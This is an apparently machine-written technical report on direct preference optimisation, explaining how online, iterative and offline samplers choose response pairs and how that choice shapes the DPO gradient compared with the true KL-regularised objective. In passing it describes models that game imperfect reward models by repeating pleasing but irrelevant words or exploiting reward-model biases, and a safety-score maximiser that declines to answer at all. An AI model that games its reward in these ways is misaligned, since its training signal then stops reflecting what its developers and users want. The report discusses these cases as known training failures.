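# Sampling Response Pairs in Online and Iterative Preference Optimisation, and Its Effect on the Training Gradient

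## The training loop, the loss and the true objective

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response a judge preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high reward. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the comparisons with a classification loss.

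The original form of DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs. Many later versions generate new pairs during training, which requires choosing the model or mixture of models that produces the two responses. The rule for producing them is the *sampler*, and it affects the direction in which each training step moves the model.

### One prompt through the loop

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) illustrate the loop with a question about which places to visit in Paris. The current model generates two responses. One recommends Notre-Dame, and the other advises the user to skip Paris and travel in the French countryside. A labeller compares them and, say, prefers the Notre-Dame response. The training code then computes the DPO loss for this pair and takes a gradient step, a small change to the model's parameters that lowers the loss.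 This makes the Notre-Dame response more probable relative to the countryside response. The updated model then responds to the next prompt, and its responses will differ slightly from those the earlier model would have given.

The labeller can be a person, another language model or a reward model. Guo and colleagues used a large version of Google's PaLM 2, and showed it each pair in both orders because such judges tend to favour a response for its position. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) used a trained reward model in place of human labellers, and took from it only a preference label for each pair.

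### The true objective

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model is then called a *policy*, and the probability is written $\pi(y \mid x)$. A response is a sequence of tokens (word pieces), and its probability is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of the token log-probabilities, usually a large negative number. Training changes the parameters $\theta$ of the current policy $\pi_\theta$ and leaves the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ fixed. The reference policy is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses).

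To connect labels with quality, most of this literature relies on the *Bradley-Terry model*. Every response has an unknown score, the *oracle reward* $r^*$, and the labeller prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability

$$P(y^a \succ y^b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y^a) - r^*(x,y^b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be labelled the winner. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

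Reward alone makes a poor target. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a model that maximises a safety score and ends up declining to answer at all. Imperfect reward models add a second danger, because a language model can learn to repeat pleasing but irrelevant words. The usual remedy is a penalty on the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* from the reference:

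$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. In words: let the policy generate responses, and average how much more probable each one is, on a log scale, under the policy than under the reference. The result is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The *true objective* combines reward and penalty:

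$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The weight $\beta > 0$ sets the price of drifting away from the reference. Two trained models from the experiments of Feng and colleagues, who set $\beta = 0.1$, show the trade. One had an average reward of −10.16 and a KL divergence of 35.20, so its $J$ was −10.16 − 3.52 = −13.68. The other earned a lower reward, −10.51, but had drifted less, with a KL divergence of 22.86 and therefore a $J$ of −12.80. By the true objective the second model is better. (The reward model stands in for the oracle in these figures.)

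The policy that maximises $J$ has a closed form. For a single prompt, Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the objective in a way that amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r^*(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r^*(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

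where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Only the last term of the first line depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two arguments coincide, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. It is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. The reweighting can be fierce: at $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of one point multiplies the odds of a response by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

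### From the objective to the loss

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly. The oracle reward is unknown, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r^*(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model. What remains expresses the chance of each label through policies alone. Putting the policy in training where $\pi^*$ stood gives the *implicit reward*,

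$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

and the DPO loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;(y^a,y^b)\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^w) - r_\theta(x,y^\ell)\big)\Big].$$

The labeller marks one response in the pair $(y^a, y^b)$ as the winner $y^w$ and the other as the loser $y^\ell$, and the expectation also averages over this label. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model would give the observed label if the implicit reward were the oracle reward.

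| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\pi_\theta$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, $\pi^*$ | current policy, reference policy, policy that maximises $J$ |
| $r^*$, $r_\theta$ | oracle reward, implicit reward |
| $\beta$ | weight on the KL penalty; larger values keep the policy closer to the reference |
| $\rho$, $\mu$ | distribution of prompts, distribution of response pairs (the sampler) |
| $y^w$, $y^\ell$ | preferred and dispreferred response of a labelled pair |
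| $J$, $\mathcal{L}$ | true objective (higher is better), DPO loss (lower is better) |

Notation differs between papers. Xiong and colleagues write $\eta$ for $\beta$, and Guo and colleagues use $\rho$ for the model that generated the responses in a dataset.

### One pair in numbers

The code that Rafailov and colleagues published needs four log probabilities per pair, plus $\beta$, for which their default is 0.1. Take invented values for the Paris example:

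| | $\log \pi_\theta$ | $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Log ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notre-Dame (winner) | −42 | −45 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Countryside (loser) | −38 | −39 | 1 | 0.1 |

The implicit rewards differ by 0.2, and $\sigma(0.2) \approx 0.550$, so the loss is $-\log 0.550 \approx 0.598$. If the labeller had picked the countryside answer instead, the loss would be 0.798. Before training, the two policies are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$.

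The current policy is still about 55 times more likely to generate the loser than the winner, since their log probabilities differ by 4. The implicit reward still ranks the winner higher because it measures only how much each response's log probability has changed from the reference policy.

The gradient step raises the log probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. Its weight is $\beta\,\sigma(r_\theta(x,y^\ell) - r_\theta(x,y^w))$, which here is 0.1 × 0.450 = 0.045. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly get more weight.

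Now suppose the oracle rewards of the two answers differ by 1. Labellers would then choose Notre-Dame 73% of the time, while the implicit rewards predict 55%. Averaged over many such labels, the loss falls as the gap between the log ratios grows from 2 to 10, where the implicit rewards also differ by 1, and rises beyond that. Even at its minimum, the average loss is about 0.58, because the labels are noisy.

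### Offline, iterative and online DPO

Versions of DPO differ in when the pairs are created. In *offline* DPO, all of them exist before training starts. Rafailov and colleagues outline a method that draws both responses from the reference policy, though in practice they preferred to reuse public datasets. Offline training remains in use where generation is expensive. In *OffSeeker* (2026), for instance, a research agent's fine-tuned model first makes several attempts at each task. An evaluator model scores the attempts, and pairing the two best with the two worst yields about 21,000 training pairs.

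*Iterative* DPO works in rounds. The current policy generates responses to a large set of prompts, the labeller judges them, training runs on the whole batch, and the next round begins with the updated policy. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) attributes the use of large batches to the resources needed to update a language model. In Feng and colleagues' iterative experiments, each round covered all of the roughly 161,000 training prompts. *Online* DPO generates and labels new pairs at every training step; Guo and colleagues used batches of 128. The two methods differ in degree, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) points out that iterative DPO with a batch of one pair is essentially online DPO.

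Some authors also call a method iterative when it replaces the reference policy with the latest policy after each round. This changes the objective, because $J$ contains the reference. Xiong and colleagues keep the reference fixed, and observe that updating it resembles optimising the reward without a KL penalty. In this report, "iterative DPO" means the version with a fixed reference, unless a paper's variant requires otherwise.

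*Online* is also easy to confuse with *on-policy*. Guo and colleagues call feedback online when it arrives during training, and call learning on-policy when the responses come from the current policy. A method can therefore be online even if it draws its pairs from another distribution.

Training on fresh pairs usually helps, but freshness probably doesn't explain the whole gain. In the human evaluation by Guo and colleagues on summaries of Reddit posts, online DPO won 63.74% of comparisons with offline DPO and lost 7.69%. However, the online runs learned from an AI judge, while the offline runs learned from existing human labels. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed much of this confound by starting both arms from the same human comparisons. The online arm used them to train a preference model, which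 then labelled new responses. Online training still did better at an equal KL divergence on four datasets. They used IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared-error loss, so the result applies to DPO only by analogy. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO outperforms offline DPO across model sizes, but traces part of the gap to the separate preference model that the iterative runs maintain.

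### The sampler as a free choice

The Bradley-Terry model determines the probability of a pair's label regardless of which policy generated the responses, so the DPO loss does not specify the sampling distribution $\mu$. The offline and online algorithms of Tang and colleagues use the same loss formula and hyperparameters, and differ only in the distribution of the responses. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, define DPO with one sampler for the first response and another for the second, either of which may depend on the current policy. When a sampler does, changing $\theta$ also changes which pairs are sampled, but the gradient does not pass through the sampling step, so the update treats the pairs as fixed.

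The choice of sampler would not affect where training ends if labels were unlimited, the policy were flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$, and every pair had some chance of being sampled. Each pair's average loss is lowest when the implicit reward difference equals the oracle reward difference, and $\pi^*$ achieves this for all pairs at once, so minimising $\mathcal{L}$ would lead to $\pi^*$.

Real training is far from that setting. Xiong and colleagues stress that no realistic dataset covers the space of responses, which grows exponentially with length. Labels are limited, training stops after a finite number of steps, and a model that cannot fit every pair has to trade errors on some against errors on others. The sampler determines which errors weigh most in the loss. $J$ is weighted differently because it depends on the responses the policy generates, so a policy can lower its loss on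 pairs it would almost never produce while $J$ barely changes. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in which offline policies were better than online ones at identifying the winner of a pair, but worse at generating good responses.

Minimising the loss $\mathcal{L}$ fits the policy to the labels, but the user wants $J$ to rise. Feng and colleagues argue that nothing in the construction of DPO ensures that each step that reduces the loss also raises $J$, even when both responses come from the current policy. Like Shi and colleagues, they propose drawing some of the pairs from mixtures of the current and the reference policy. How much this aligns the two objectives, if at all, depends on the gradients of $\mathcal{L}$ and $J$ and on what happens when the responses are sampled from a real language model.

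## Common ways to choose the response pairs

Developers choose the sampler from a few common recipes. Each recipe specifies which policies generate the candidate responses and how to choose two of those candidates for the labeller. Both choices change the pair distribution $\mu$, and some recipes take four times as much compute per pair as others.

### Stored pairs, plain sampling and mixed models

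Using a stored dataset takes the least compute. UltraFeedback, which several experiments below use, contains tens of thousands of prompts, each with four responses from a range of language models. For such a dataset, $\mu$ cannot be written as a formula. The dataset also stays fixed as the policy changes, so its responses may differ greatly from what the policy would now generate.

Plain sampling draws both responses independently from the current policy:

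$$\mu(y^a,y^b\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y^a\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^b\mid x).$$

The Paris example works this way. One drawback is that a confident policy often produces nearly the same answer twice. The gradient terms that raise the winner's probability and lower the loser's then almost cancel, so the label has little effect on the policy.

Developers get more varied pairs by raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, or by using several models. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta sampled the two responses from different variants of the model and varied the temperature. Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant describes deploying several training snapshots at once, because reinforcement learning had narrowed the range of responses. Picking a snapshot at random for each response amounts to sampling from the average of their probabilities, so any response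 that at least one snapshot would plausibly write can still appear.

### The best and worst of several candidates

Best-of-$N$ sampling generates $N$ responses to a prompt and keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. For the Paris question, the current policy might write eight answers, a reward model would score them, and the top and bottom answers would form the training pair. Feng and colleagues credit this version, with $N=8$, to Xiong and colleagues.

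Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a new draw from the current policy scores below $y$. Ignoring ties, the best and worst of $N$ draws have the distributions

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y\mid x)=N\,F(y)^{N-1}\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad \pi_{\text{worst}}(y\mid x)=N\,(1-F(y))^{N-1}\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

With $N=8$, a response at the very top of the policy's quality range is selected as the best eight times as often as it would be drawn in a single sample, and a response of median quality is selected a sixteenth as often. On average, the best and worst of the eight fall at the 89th and 11th percentiles, compared with the 67th and 33rd for the better and worse of two samples, so training concentrates on pairs with a clear difference in quality.

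If a reward model scores the candidates and the top one always counts as the winner, the label is deterministic rather than a noisy Bradley-Terry choice. The DPO loss for that pair then keeps falling as the winner's implicit reward rises further above the loser's. Because the loss has no minimum at the oracle reward difference, the earlier argument that minimising it leads to $\pi^*$ no longer applies.

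Feng and colleagues avoid this by ranking the eight candidates with the implicit reward and sending only the top and bottom ones to the oracle for an ordinary preference label. These are the candidates whose probability training has raised most and lowered most relative to the reference policy, which may not be the ones a labeller would rate best and worst. Before any training, the implicit rewards are all zero, so the method cannot rank the candidates.

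In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) pair the best of $K$ candidates with one ordinary draw. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) check answers to maths problems automatically and pair a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. They skip a prompt when its candidates are all correct or all incorrect. This removes very easy and very hard problems, so the sampler also changes the distribution of prompts.

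### Drawing on the reference policy

Hybrid sampling takes one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, so $\mu(y^a,y^b\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y^a\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^b\mid x)$. Feng and colleagues attribute it to Xie and colleagues (2024), who combine it with a change to the loss that encourages optimistic exploration. At the start of training the two policies are identical, so hybrid sampling is the same as plain sampling. Later, the reference policy can still produce responses that the current policy has nearly stopped generating, so these responses can be labelled again, which would almost never happen under plain sampling.

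Rejection sampling aims at the policy where training should end. Draw a response from the reference policy and accept it with probability

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward any response can get. Accepted responses have probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which is exactly $\pi^*$ if $r$ is the oracle reward. Liu and colleagues, in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2024), use a trained reward model for $r$, so they approximate the best policy for that model.

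Rejection sampling is wasteful at small $\beta$ because the reweighting is so steep. At $\beta=0.1$, it accepts a candidate one point below the maximum reward about once in 22,000 tries. With a pool of realistic size, it then keeps little besides the highest-reward candidates and behaves much like best-of-$N$. With a large $\beta$, it accepts nearly every candidate, so the accepted responses have nearly the same distribution as samples from the reference policy.

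### What each pair costs

Feng and colleagues count the cost of a pair in responses generated and responses judged:

| Sampler | First response | Second response | Generated | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | current policy | current policy | 2 | 2 |
| Hybrid | current policy | reference policy | 2 | 2 |
| Best-of-8, oracle scores | best of 8 | worst of 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Best-of-8, implicit reward | best of 8 | worst of 8 | 8 | 2 |

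Judging 8,000 responses yields 4,000 plain pairs, but only 1,000 best-of-8 pairs if the oracle scores all eight candidates. If people do the judging, this difference probably determines which method to use. If a reward model does it, judging takes little compute and most of the compute goes to generation. These counts exclude the computation of implicit rewards, which requires the reference policy to process all eight candidates. This takes far less time than generating them, since a model can process the tokens of a finished text in parallel. The number of candidates that rejection sampling needs varies, because the acceptance rate depends on the prompt, the reward and $\beta$.

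### Which responses the update can reach

Kim and colleagues analyse what the sampler does to a single gradient step. They treat the implicit reward of each response as something training can adjust separately. To first order in the learning rate $\alpha$, the change is then

$$\Delta r_\theta(x,y)\approx 2\alpha\,p(x,y)\,g(x,y)^2\,\big[P_w(y\mid x)-P_{w,\theta}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $p(x,y)$ measures how often the prompt and response appear in the data, and $g$ is the derivative of the implicit reward with respect to its parameter. $P_w$ is the true chance that $y$ beats the other response in its pair, and $P_{w,\theta}$ is the chance predicted by the current implicit rewards. If a response beats its opponents 80% of the time and the implicit rewards predict 55%, its probability goes up, and sampling it twice as often doubles the step. A response that the sampler never produces gets no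 update, however good it is.

Real language models share parameters between responses, so the last statement holds only loosely for them. When Kim and colleagues took one step on a single pair, the probability of a response similar in meaning to the winner rose too. When they used a whole batch of pairs, the probabilities of many winning responses fell. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and Kim and colleagues attribute it partly to similarity in meaning between responses.

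To isolate the effect of better samples, they use a toy model in which a response is a single number. The reward is minus the squared distance from a target, and the policy is a normal distribution centred on its current guess. They compare plain sampling with their best-of-$K$ pairs through the curvature of the loss, which indicates how precisely the data determine the parameters. The curvature is proportional to $\eta+1$, where $\eta$ is the average squared distance of the first response from the policy's mean, in units of the policy's variance, so plain sampling has $\eta=1$.

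If the guess is off by two standard deviations, and $K$ is large enough to include a near-perfect candidate, $\eta$ is about 4 and the curvature is 2.5 times that of plain sampling. If the guess is already right, the best candidate lies close to the mean, so $\eta$ is at most about 0.5 and the curvature is at most three quarters that of plain sampling. In this model, best-of-$K$ therefore helps early, while the policy is far from its target, and hurts near the end. Kim and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the gradient that grows with the error, but this doesn't prove that the gradient itself is larger.

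The gains with an 8-billion-parameter language model were modest. Replacing the preferred responses in UltraFeedback with the reference policy's own top-scoring responses produced a model that won 52.7% of comparisons against a model trained with DPO on the original data. A second round, with new candidates from the improved model, reached 58.6% against the same baseline. That round also continued training from the first-round model, so better data and extra training both contributed to the higher win rate.

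In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that the quality of the chosen response affected performance more than the quality of the rejected one. They used a reward model to sort responses into five quality tiers, then varied one side of the pair at a time. They measured performance with AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against a baseline, with a correction for length. On UltraFeedback prompts, with the worst response always rejected, raising the chosen response from the second-lowest tier to the best increased the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best response always chosen, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the rejected tier changed.

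The first of these comparisons also widens the gap between the two responses. Pan and colleagues therefore kept the chosen responses identical and widened the gap through the rejected ones alone, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points. If this holds generally, most of the benefit of best-of-$N$ comes from finding a good chosen response, and using the worst candidate as the rejected one adds little. Pan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Khaki and colleagues (2024), in which pairing the best candidate with a random one did about as well as pairing it with the worst.

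Pan and colleagues also consider a half-fresh sampler, with chosen responses from a fixed high-quality source and rejected responses from the current policy. When $\beta$ is small, the weight on each pair is close to one half, so the rejected responses contribute roughly

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

The expectation is zero because the probabilities always sum to one, whatever the parameters. Only the chosen responses are left to set the direction, and the gradient becomes approximately

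$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^w\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

Half-fresh sampling, where only the losing response comes from the current policy, is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a small KL penalty. With prompts from the Open Assistant dataset, the model trained this way scored 19.0% on AlpacaEval, and the one trained with plain fine-tuning scored 18.7%. With UltraFeedback, the scores were 37.6% and 35.8%, which are close but perhaps not as nearly identical as the paper claims. The result doesn't extend to online DPO with two fresh responses, where the winner also comes from the current policy.

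### Fresh pairs against stored pairs

Tang and colleagues also tested explanations for the online advantage they had found. Neither the wider coverage of online data nor the low absolute quality of the stored responses convincingly explained it. Offline training did improve when the stored responses came from a distribution close to the starting policy. Tajwar and colleagues (2024) reached a compatible view. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises their work as showing that methods that sample from the current policy generally do better.

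*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) compared online and offline DPO with the same hyperparameters and the same number of gradient steps, and online DPO performed better. Training an offline DPO model further with online DPO also gave better results than a second offline epoch, even though the reward model that labelled the new responses was trained on the same human preferences as the offline run. Neither extra gradient steps nor extra human data can explain the advantage of online training in these experiments.

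How fresh do the responses have to be? Lanchantin and colleagues varied the number of training steps between updates of the model that generates the responses. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and on general instructions they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates according to a reward model:

| Generator updated | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Never (offline) | 53.2 | 39.4 |
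| Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Every 5 steps | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Every step (online) | 83.1 | 62.8 |

Arena-Hard is a similar benchmark with harder prompts. GPT-4 was the judge in both columns. On the Math500 test, a generator updated every 100 steps gave 58.9% accuracy, against 53.7% offline and between 58.1% and 58.7% for the fully online methods. The offline arm used responses from the starting model itself, so its worse results can't be due to data from a different model. Somewhat stale responses seem fine as long as the generator is updated periodically. Some configurations updated the reference policy together with the generator, which alters the objective and complicates the comparison.

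The advantage of online DPO over offline DPO may also depend on the number of labels. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compares the two at equal label budgets, though for models that predict protein structures. In its results for a single protein, the two methods scored almost the same with 100 labels. With 1,000 labels, online DPO reached an average structural similarity score of 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget.

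The September 2026 study *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* roughly indicates how much of the gap between offline and iterative DPO comes from the separate preference model rather than from freshness. Its controlled experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with a separate "golden" reward model as ground truth. Offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.26%. Iterative DPO reached 41.24% after one round, 61.84% after two and 72.69% after three, so it overtook offline DPO only in the third round. Iterative DPO took 2.67 hours to train, compared with 0.92 hours for offline DPO.

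In the same study, another offline run used the stored pairs together with the probabilities that a separate preference model assigned to each label. It reached 67.95%, about halfway from offline to iterative DPO, without any new responses. This is still nearly five points below iterative DPO, although the abstract describes the two methods as comparable. Iterative DPO's use of new responses is an obvious possible explanation for the gap.

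### Where fresh pairs do not help

Sun and colleagues found clear exceptions. They trained three models on either stored UltraFeedback responses or fresh responses from the model itself, and had the same preference model label both kinds. The first round changed the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate as follows:

| Starting model | Before | Stored pairs | Fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.59 | +3.14 | +9.45 |
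| Zephyr-7B (fine-tuned only) | 8.12 | +12.65 | +5.58 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.81 | +0.16 | −1.60 |

After one round on stored pairs, the result for Zephyr reversed. A second round added 12.51 points with fresh pairs but only 3.00 with stored pairs. Phi-2 did better with stored pairs in every configuration, though the differences are small and its scores stayed near 6%.

Sun and colleagues explain this with a two-stage account in which a model first needs diverse data to learn the preferences at all, and later benefits from high-quality data of its own. The coverage argument supports this. A weak policy rarely writes a good response, so its own pairs contain little worth reinforcing, while stored responses from stronger models provide good examples. Developers still decide how to combine the two sources by experiment. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compares several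 strategies for combining offline and online DPO.

A small share of fresh data can be enough to improve a model. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of a high-quality dataset with pairs containing fresh responses, and the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Replacing 20% brought no further gain, and the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, fell by about two points. With low-quality stored data, replacing 10% raised the win rate by only 1.9 points.

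The labeller can also remove the benefit of online sampling. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, offline DPO gained about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline and varied much more. *CroCo* attributes this to online training exploiting the biases of an external reward model. This explanation can't hold in general, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used an external reward model and saw large gains. Both results would make sense if the reward model in *CroCo* were less reliable in some of the languages, but neither experiment tests this.

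The September 2026 study provides better evidence on the labeller, because it deliberately flipped some of the labels used to train the preference model. With 30% flipped, three rounds of iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, 54.40% to 49.13%. With 45% flipped, offline DPO scored 37.62%, while iterative DPO fell from 19.34% after the first round to 11.33% after the third. Selecting the best and worst candidates probably made this worse, since it favours the responses that the preference model scores most extremely, including those it scores wrongly.

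## Why the loss gradient differs from the gradient of the true objective

The experiments so far compare trained models and show little about how a sampler affects a single update. To examine this, Feng and colleagues derive the gradients of the true objective $J$ and the DPO loss as averages over pairs of responses. Under plain sampling, the two averages run over the same pairs and differ only in the weight given to each pair.

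### The gradient of the true objective

The derivation rests on two facts. The reference policy is fixed, so the implicit reward changes only through the current policy:

$$\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

And because probabilities sum to one, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses.

Start with the reward part of $J$. The parameters affect the expected reward only by changing how probable each response is, and $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, so

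$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r^*]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r^*\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r^*\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta].$$

In the KL penalty the parameters appear twice, in the response probabilities and in the log ratio being averaged. The log ratio contributes $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$, which is zero. The response probabilities contribute a term like the one above, with the log ratio $r_\theta/\beta$ in place of $r^*$:

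$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{\beta^2}\,\mathbb{E}[r_\theta\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta].$$

Subtracting $\beta$ times this from the reward part gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r^*-r_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta\big].$$

So $J$ rises fastest when training raises responses whose oracle reward is high relative to their implicit reward, and lowers the others. Only relative values matter here, since adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the average unchanged. The formula can therefore be rewritten with reward differences. Let $\Delta r^*=r^*(x,y^a)-r^*(x,y^b)$, and define $\Delta r_\theta$ in the same way. For two independent draws, the average product of two differences is twice the covariance, which gives

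$$\nabla_\theta J=\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho;\;y^a,y^b\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[(\Delta r^*-\Delta r_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y^a)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y^b)\big)\Big].$$

The weight on each pair is its *reward error*, $\Delta r^*-\Delta r_\theta$.

### The gradient of the loss

Now take one pair under the DPO loss and average over its possible labels. Response $a$ wins with probability $p^*=\sigma(\Delta r^*)$, so with $z=\Delta r_\theta$ the expected loss is $-p^*\log\sigma(z)-(1-p^*)\log\sigma(-z)$. Its derivative with respect to $z$ is

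$$-p^*\sigma(-z)+(1-p^*)\sigma(z)=\sigma(z)-p^*.$$

Averaging over pairs from any sampler $\mu$ then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho;\;(y^a,y^b)\sim\mu}\Big[\big(\sigma(\Delta r^*)-\sigma(\Delta r_\theta)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y^a)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y^b)\big)\Big].$$

Here the weight is the *probability error*, the true chance that $a$ wins minus the chance that the implicit rewards predict.

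In the Paris example, the implicit rewards differed by 0.2 and the oracle rewards by 1. About 73% of labels favour Notre-Dame and push its implicit reward up relative to the countryside answer, each with weight 0.450. The other 27% push the opposite way with weight 0.550. The net push is 0.181, which equals the probability error (0.731 − 0.550), while the reward error is 0.8.

### The slope of the sigmoid

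For small errors, the probability error is approximately the reward error multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid at the implicit reward gap:

$$\sigma(\Delta r^*)-\sigma(\Delta r_\theta)\approx\sigma'(\Delta r_\theta)\,(\Delta r^*-\Delta r_\theta),\qquad \sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z).$$

| Implicit reward gap | Predicted win rate of the favoured response | Slope | Slope relative to gap 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
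| 0 | 50.0% | 0.250 | 100% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 79% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 42% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 7% |

If every pair had the same slope, the mismatch would only rescale the gradient, and a different learning rate would compensate. When all gaps are close to zero, plain sampling gives $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\approx-\frac{\beta}{2}\nabla_\theta J$, so gradient descent on the loss is approximately gradient ascent on $J$. When some gaps are large and others small, the slope varies between pairs, which changes the gradient's direction. Plain sampling then corrects the pairs with large implicit gaps too weakly.

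The correction is weak because the labels are distributed almost exactly as predicted. If the implicit gap is 4 and the oracle gap is 5, the predicted win rate is 98.2% and the true one is 99.3%. Removing the one-point difference would therefore barely reduce the loss, even though the missing point of reward counts in full in $J$.

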